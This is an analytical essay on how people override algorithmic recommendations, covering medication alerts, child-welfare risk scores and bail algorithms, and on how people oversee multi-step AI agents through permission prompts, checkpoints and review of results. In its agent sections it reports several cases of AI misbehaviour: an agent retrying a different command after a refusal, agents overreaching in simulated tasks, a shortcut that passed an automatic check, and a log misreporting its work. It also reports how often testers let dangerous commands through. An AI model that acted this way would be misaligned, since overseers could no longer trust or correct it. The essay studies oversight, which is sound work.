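Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug they order may interact with another, cause an allergic reaction or exceed a safe dose. Most of these systems apply fixed rules instead of a trained model, but the doctor still has to accept or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers who checked the overrides, often against patients' records, judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

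A high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are ignoring good advice. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports on 157,483 warnings across about two million orders. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of warning.

| Warning about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
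| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy warnings and usually wrong to override the kidney warnings. Doctors who see an allergy warning often know that the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction.

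These judgements depend on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction warnings in primary care during the same three years, 2009 to 2011. Its reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table, even though they had picked the doctors who overrode most often. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the gap probably reflects different standards or sets of warnings.

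### Why most warnings can be false

Medication warnings have the same problem as alarms for rare machine faults: most can be false even if the model is accurate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous. A model flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It therefore gives 45 true warnings and about 498 false ones, so only 8% of its warnings are true. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases are dangerous, and the model flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

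$$\text{share of warnings that are true} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A doctor with perfect judgement would override 92% of this model's warnings. An override rate above 90% could therefore mean that doctors are ignoring the software or that they are using it perfectly.

The table shows what happens if one number changes and the others stay the same.

| | Warnings | True warnings | Share true |
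|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 543 | 45 | 8% |
| Flags every dangerous prescription | 548 | 50 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of safe prescriptions | 145 | 45 | 31% |
| Danger is ten times as common | 925 | 450 | 49% |

Because almost all prescriptions are safe, catching more of the dangerous ones barely changes the share of warnings that are true. Reducing false warnings raises that share much more.

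Real warnings can be just as unreliable. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the share for all warnings may be higher.

Frequent false warnings can cause alert fatigue, in which doctors stop considering each warning properly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss true warnings.

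### Showing fewer warnings

A stricter filter can prevent more harm even if it hides some true warnings. If doctors act on 30% of the 45 true warnings in the example, they prevent about 14 dangerous prescriptions. Suppose a filter cuts the total from 543 warnings to 100, of which 35 are true. If doctors now act on 60% of the true warnings, they prevent 21 dangerous prescriptions. The filter prevents more dangerous prescriptions overall as long as doctors act on at least 39% of the remaining true warnings.

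Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, tested software that warned only about high-risk drug interactions. Nine Dutch intensive care units, with 9,887 patients, switched to it one after another in random order. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses before the switch and 26.2 after it, a fall of 26%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and units, the fall was 12% (with a margin of error from 5% to 18%).

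Only five of the units had interaction warnings before the trial. The other four went from no warnings to a short list of important ones, so the 12% combines the effects of removing unimportant warnings and introducing important ones.

Machine learning can reduce the number of warnings much further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that gave almost 100 times fewer warnings than the hospital's older, rule-based software. The new warnings were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The last figure is probably a rate per warning, in which case doctors changed about 92% fewer prescriptions in total. Some of the changes they no longer made may have been unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't show how many. Doctors may also take the absence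 of a warning as a sign of safety, as they may when a system withholds its predictions.

Warnings seem to improve prescribing overall, though weaker studies found a benefit more often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit in 8 of 13 randomised trials and 50 of 56 other studies. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and 7 of those found a benefit. One of the 7 was the Dutch trial, where patients spent less time in intensive care.

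### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, and another estimates the chance that the child will be reported again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

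The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the true values, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

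Their test compares reports that showed the same score. When the shown score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often, so they must have been responding to something other than the score. This conclusion holds even if the fault did not affect reports at random, because the test doesn't assume that the two groups were otherwise alike.

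Later visits suggest the workers were right to be concerned. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the reports shown with a mistakenly low score of 11 to 15, compared with 15% of the other reports in that range. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

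Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected for overestimates.

The workers did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among reports that met the mandatory threshold when the researchers recalculated the scores, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

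They also had three advantages that help explain the result: they had heard the call, could look up the correct records that the tool had failed to read, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers hired later would do as well. The tool showed no explanation or input values. The researchers think showing them could have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the original records.

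This kind of error was easier to correct than many others because the right information was available elsewhere. If a model is wrong because the records are wrong, a worker who consults the same records will probably make the same mistake. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so although the study shows that workers could compensate for a broken tool, it doesn't show that their overrides would improve on a working one.

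### Judges who override risk scores

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether overrides improve on a working tool. They studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, in which 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

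An algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, for an overall rate of 18%.

Judges can override an algorithm because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred a different cut-off would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

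The difficulty is that the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers solved this by using differences between judges. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. For a given cut-off, the estimate works as follows:

1. Take all the defendants whose risk scores are below the cut-off.
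2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a straight line through the results for all the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

For example, suppose that judges who release 80% of the group see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending a line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, the estimated misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as the algorithm would. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually didn't have to extend far.

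| Compared with | Judges who did worse | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm at the same release rate | 90% | 6 points |
| Releasing people at random | 69% | 14 points |

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is strong, but the comparison with random release is much less certain. The result also held when the researchers counted only one type of misconduct or weighted each type by its social cost.

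The judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. Of every 1,000 defendants, they released about 830, of whom 132 (15.9%) committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 147 (14.7%) would have done so if everyone had been released. Only 15 of the 170 people detained would therefore have committed misconduct, or 9%, a lower rate than among those the judges released. The 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

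The better judges had similar experience to the other judges and overrode the algorithm about as often, for similar defendants. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges placed more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the others placed more weight on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

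The results may differ from those in Allegheny County partly because the judges and the call workers had different information. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that contained all of the algorithm's inputs and some further details, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The call workers had the call and a database with correct records. The studies also used different standards. Nobody has shown that the call workers would have done better than a correct score, and the judges never faced a fault like the one in Allegheny County.

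### Reasons, approvals and hard stops

Institutions can try to prevent bad overrides by making people explain them. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 interaction warnings at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the drug but promised to take a recommended precaution. Counting these overrides as rejections exaggerates how much advice doctors ignore, provided they keep the promise. However, selecting a reason from a list takes a second and doesn't show that the doctor took the precaution.

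A stronger measure is to require approval or block the action. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. Strictness probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because hospitals tend to reserve the strictest level for the most serious problems.

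Any obstacle to overriding also prevents some good overrides. Suppose a rule requiring approval for overrides stops half of the good ones and half of the bad ones. If 88 of every 100 overrides are inappropriate, as with the kidney warnings in the outpatient study, the rule prevents 44 bad overrides and 6 good ones. With the allergy warnings, it would prevent 4 bad overrides and 46 good ones. A hospital should therefore set the rule separately for each type of warning, based on reviews of past overrides rather than on the override rate.

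Blocking can do harm even when it changes prescribing as intended. Bell and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an almost unavoidable block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors prescribed the two drugs together less often, but some patients waited longer for an antibiotic they needed and others stopped warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early.

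Approval rules also often apply in only one direction. Allegheny's call workers needed approval to skip an investigation that the tool had labelled mandatory, but not to investigate a family with a low score. The rule therefore favours investigation when a worker disagrees with a high score. Workers still skipped 34% of the investigations labelled mandatory.

### Blame and workload

A recommendation can protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which Kentucky bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a lenient mistake, because they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, judges may follow a recommendation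 without believing it is more accurate than their own view.

Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. In earlier laboratory experiments, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance. An election may work differently because voters are more likely to notice a crime by someone a judge released than the detention of someone who would have behaved well.

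Workload also seems to affect overriding, though the evidence is indirect. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors who received 20 or fewer warnings in three years overrode 70% of them, on average. Those who received more overrode 90.5%. Frequent warnings may have worn these doctors down, but a doctor who overrides a warning and keeps prescribing the same drug will also receive more warnings. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate, so doctors were also overriding warnings they should have heeded.

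### Article 14 and Green's objection

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system.

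These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many in policing, justice and public services. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

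In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies of this kind and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies assume they can, such as recognise wrong predictions and correct for bias. Second, the promise of human oversight therefore gives false assurance that a faulty algorithm is safe to adopt, and when the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the person who failed to override it instead of on the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

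Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Giving overseers training and time would not be enough without such evidence. Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers "have many cases to review", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

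The bail study is evidence of the first flaw, since nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm. The Allegheny study is the strongest evidence against it, and Green acknowledges that study. Call workers noticed high-risk cases that a faulty score had missed, while a fully automated system would have treated those cases like any others with the same score. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm also show that some people have this ability, even if few do.

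Another reply is that overriding can be worth keeping as insurance against faults. Suppose that overrides add 2 mistakes per 100 decisions when a system works normally, but prevent 20 per 100 when it has a serious fault. Overriding then reduces the total number of mistakes only if the fault affects more than about 9% of cases. If each mistake during a fault does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, overriding reduces total harm if the fault affects more than about 2% of cases. An agency has less need of this insurance if it can detect faults quickly in another way, such as by comparing a sample of scores with recalculated ones.

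These replies count against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but they don't undermine Green's proposal. Whether oversight works evidently depends on the people, the information they have and the kinds of error the system makes, which is a reason to test it in each setting before relying on it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. Users might still accept most of the errors even if a company provided an override button and a warning about over-reliance.

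Testing whether overrides improve on the algorithm would be easier for a whole institution than for individuals. One compromise is to let only the better judges override it. In Angelova and colleagues' study, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for chance). But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably which judges were better than the algorithm.

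## Overriding agents that take many steps

A radiologist or a judge usually responds to one prediction at a time. An agent makes a series of decisions, and each depends on the ones before it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ten-step task in which the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% per step, it correctly completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. These calculations assume that errors at different steps are unrelated and that the agent never corrects its own errors.

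Later steps can hide an early error. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people check agents' work, one agent's activity list read "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th. Hotel, flight and taxi bookings made after such a mistake could all be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In a cooking game, some people saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first error, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

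A full record of an agent's work is often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. Users therefore tend to read a summary or skim the log, but both the summary and the log can be wrong. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked people to order a pizza through Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed a log that listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

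Users also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its Claude models. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, although Claude itself classified the actions.

### Four points at which a person can step in

| | What the user sees | What it costs | Errors it can catch |
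|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | One review before the work starts | Misunderstood goals and missing requirements |
| Approving each action | One command or click, often with little context | An interruption for every action | A harmful action, before it takes effect |
| Interrupting the run | Actions as they happen | Continuous attention | Errors that are visible while the agent works |
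| Reviewing the result | The finished work, a summary and a log | Inspection, plus redoing work after an error | Errors that show in the result or in a test, but too late to prevent irreversible harm |

Users seem to object to plans much more often than to single actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users reject 39% of plans but 3% of requests to perform an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach, whereas most single actions are routine. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show that people are better at spotting errors in plans. Even when a plan is good, the agent can carry it out badly.

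A single action can be hard to judge without its history. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it a minute ago, but not if it holds the only copy of the user's data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who approve actions must keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done, and that current interfaces don't support this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permission depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. If a prompt shows only the command, the user has to work out most of this.

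### Why frequent prompts give little practice at refusing

Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous requests in a five-day week. If they spend 5 seconds reading each request, they will spend an average of 83 minutes for each dangerous one they catch, even if they miss none. If they refuse 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, they will refuse 30 in every 1,000, and on average at most one of those 30 will be dangerous.

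A user who misses most dangerous requests gets even less practice refusing them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, the user in the example would correctly refuse a dangerous request about once every 15 weeks.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles alert fatigue in doctors, but fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since most also missed the early ones. None of their own code was at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than someone on a real project.

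An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but 6 of those that testers refused. Requiring both the check and the person to approve each command would have stopped only 6 more than the check alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test, so the 89% doesn't show how well the check distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

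Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because nobody randomly assigned users to either method. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it switched to automated checking by default for most subscribers in August 2026.

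### Asking about fewer actions

A system could ask only about irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the user in the example would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. If the one dangerous action is among those 8, the user has good reason to read every prompt and gets regular practice at refusing. The argument is strong, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it, because every tester saw frequent prompts. The method also depends on the system recognising which actions are risky.

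Letting users write their own rules about when an agent must ask permission seems to work less well than individual approval or automated review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Some people approved actions one by one, some had an automated reviewer, and others first set four rules. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 19 points less than automated review.

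People often approved the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. They approved 40.3% of them under individual approval, 46.1% with automated review and 66.8% with their own rules. The last figure covers only actions that the rules referred back to the user, so it doesn't show that writing rules made people less careful.

Consumer agents have used both permission prompts and automated checks. Passi and Singh note that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, it promised that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Magentic-UI also asks before an irreversible step such as a payment. But in October 2026 Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would stop asking about each action by default. An automated check would let safe actions proceed and block risky ones while Claude looked for another approach. Anthropic's figures on dangerous commands come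 from programming, so they don't show how often people would catch a wrong purchase or a misaddressed email.

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different command for the same unwanted purpose. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may just be tired of prompts. In Claude Code, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

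### Interrupting, and agents that stop to ask

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

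Anthropic thinks that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A turn without permission prompts may contain more actions, giving the user more chances to interrupt. Someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing one. People who continue for 750 sessions probably differ from those who gave up earlier.

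People also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, as they did with the web agents that Guo and colleagues studied. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user had enough help to continue alone.

Watching an agent also takes time that people wanted to save by using it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers did little monitoring while agents worked. They tried to prevent errors by configuring agents and revising plans beforehand, and they reviewed the results afterward.

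When an agent stops to ask, the user doesn't have to watch for the right moment to intervene. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are requests for approval. These figures don't show whether the questions prevent errors, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily.

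Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two participants suggested asking them all in one interruption. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Even after they noticed, the agent didn't get the resident price for either of them.

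### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a pause for the user to confirm the work so far. Zhou and colleagues developed a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$, and the next checkpoint comes after step $j$. Confirming the work takes $t_c$. If something is wrong, the user inspects the steps in order, at $t_d$ each, until they find the first error at step $m$. They then spend $t_f$ explaining the correction, and the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$ at $t_r$ each.

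Let $P$ be the chance that every step between $i$ and $j$ is right, and $q_m$ the chance that the first error is at step $m$. Let $V(i)$ be the lowest expected time still needed once the user has confirmed step $i$. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time is

$$T(i,j) = t_c + P\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\big[(m-i)\,t_d + t_f + (j-m+1)\,t_r + V(m-1)\big].$$

The best next checkpoint is the $j$ that gives the lowest total. The software finds it by working backwards from the end of the task. The formula leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt at each step because it is the same wherever the checkpoints are.

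Checking an agent's work partway through a task helps mostly by reducing the number of steps it has to redo. Suppose a task has ten steps that take 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. When a check finds a mistake, the agent redoes every step from the first mistake onward, and gets them all right. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes 4.1 steps on average. An extra check after step 5 reduces this to 2.6, which saves about 30 seconds. At 99% accuracy, the same check saves only about 5 seconds. As agents improve, fewer checkpoints will save enough time to be worthwhile, although one before an irreversible action may still be.

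Zhou and colleagues tested their checkpoints on 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with the checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end. The checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the participants, 81% preferred the checkpoints.

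This experiment is direct evidence from users that checkpoints can save time, but not that they help people notice more errors. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, and the researchers based the model's settings on agents that got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. The benefit would probably be smaller with more accurate agents. The experiment also didn't test a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway through, so it doesn't show that people need the model to place checkpoints well.

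Rollback returns the work to an earlier state so that the agent can continue from there. In this experiment, people using either method could mark the first wrong step and have the agent redo everything from that point, so the results don't show how much rollback helped. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also wanted to return to a particular step, change it and continue. That could save a lot of repeated work, but it helps only with errors that people notice and can reverse.

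### Reviewing the finished work

A good account of an agent's process can make a wrong answer more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge finished answers using three displays.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written account with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
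| Checklist of requirements and list of assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one correctly. However, each display came with different tasks, and only two of the three tasks for each had wrong answers, so the tasks could explain some of the differences between displays.

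The researchers then built an interface based on the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but its results are a reason not to assume that faster review is safer.

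### Silent defects in agent-written code

In programming, users can also review the result by running the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well 36 people did this. Each person completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, three in each of two rounds. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one that passed the tests despite a silent defect. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality.

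In one task, a program meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. The table shows how many reached each stage.

| | Both rounds (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
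| Checked more than the supplied tests | 65 | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Examined a relevant risk | 40 | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Fixed it after all these stages | 26 | 9 (25%) | 17 (49%) |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

Most people did some extra checking, but in 31 of the 71 attempts they never examined a relevant risk. Many reran the existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In the other 40 attempts, people examined a relevant risk, and in 35 of those they produced revealing evidence. Telling people to check more would therefore probably help less than showing them which requirements the supplied tests had left out.

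Participants saw their results after the first round, and in the second they fixed almost twice as many silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people targeted their checks better and interpreted what they found better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. When people had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence could be due to chance. Everyone saw their results, so the study can't separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of practice. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, and that suspicion may not carry over to ordinary work.

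People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More careful checking may explain part of this difference, but fixing a defect also takes time.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, people caught silent defects about as often before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

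The study supports giving users tests they can run and change, provided the tests cover the relevant requirements. It doesn't show how much the tests would improve results, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to use them. The people who wrote good tests may also have been better programmers. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

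### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

A correct result can hide an error in how the agent produced it. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. They distinguish between steering an agent before a run, monitoring it during the run and auditing its work afterwards.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, but a different fly could have produced a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited the agent's steps.

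Another task was to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks, and could quickly spot some errors without reading a log. But the plot could still look right if the agent attached every label to the wrong video frame. This can happen when it moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. So even a well-chosen signal reveals only some kinds of error.

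Passi and Singh argue that a stop button is of little use unless people understand the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control to change it. They want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations that use agents to give people the time and authority to intervene. Their cases are good evidence of how errors can escape notice, but they come mainly from one laboratory and don't show how common such errors are. The laboratory examined agents' work after each run, so the leg plot illustrates what monitoring could look like but is not a test of live monitoring.

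Steering can prevent some errors, but only those the user anticipates. The laboratory's researchers debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data or to specify the method in detail. In one small test, an agent did slightly worse with the shorter instructions but cost less to run. Detailed instructions also leave more work to the scientist. A scientist can tell an agent to average each fly separately, but may not think to do so until an agent has skipped that step.
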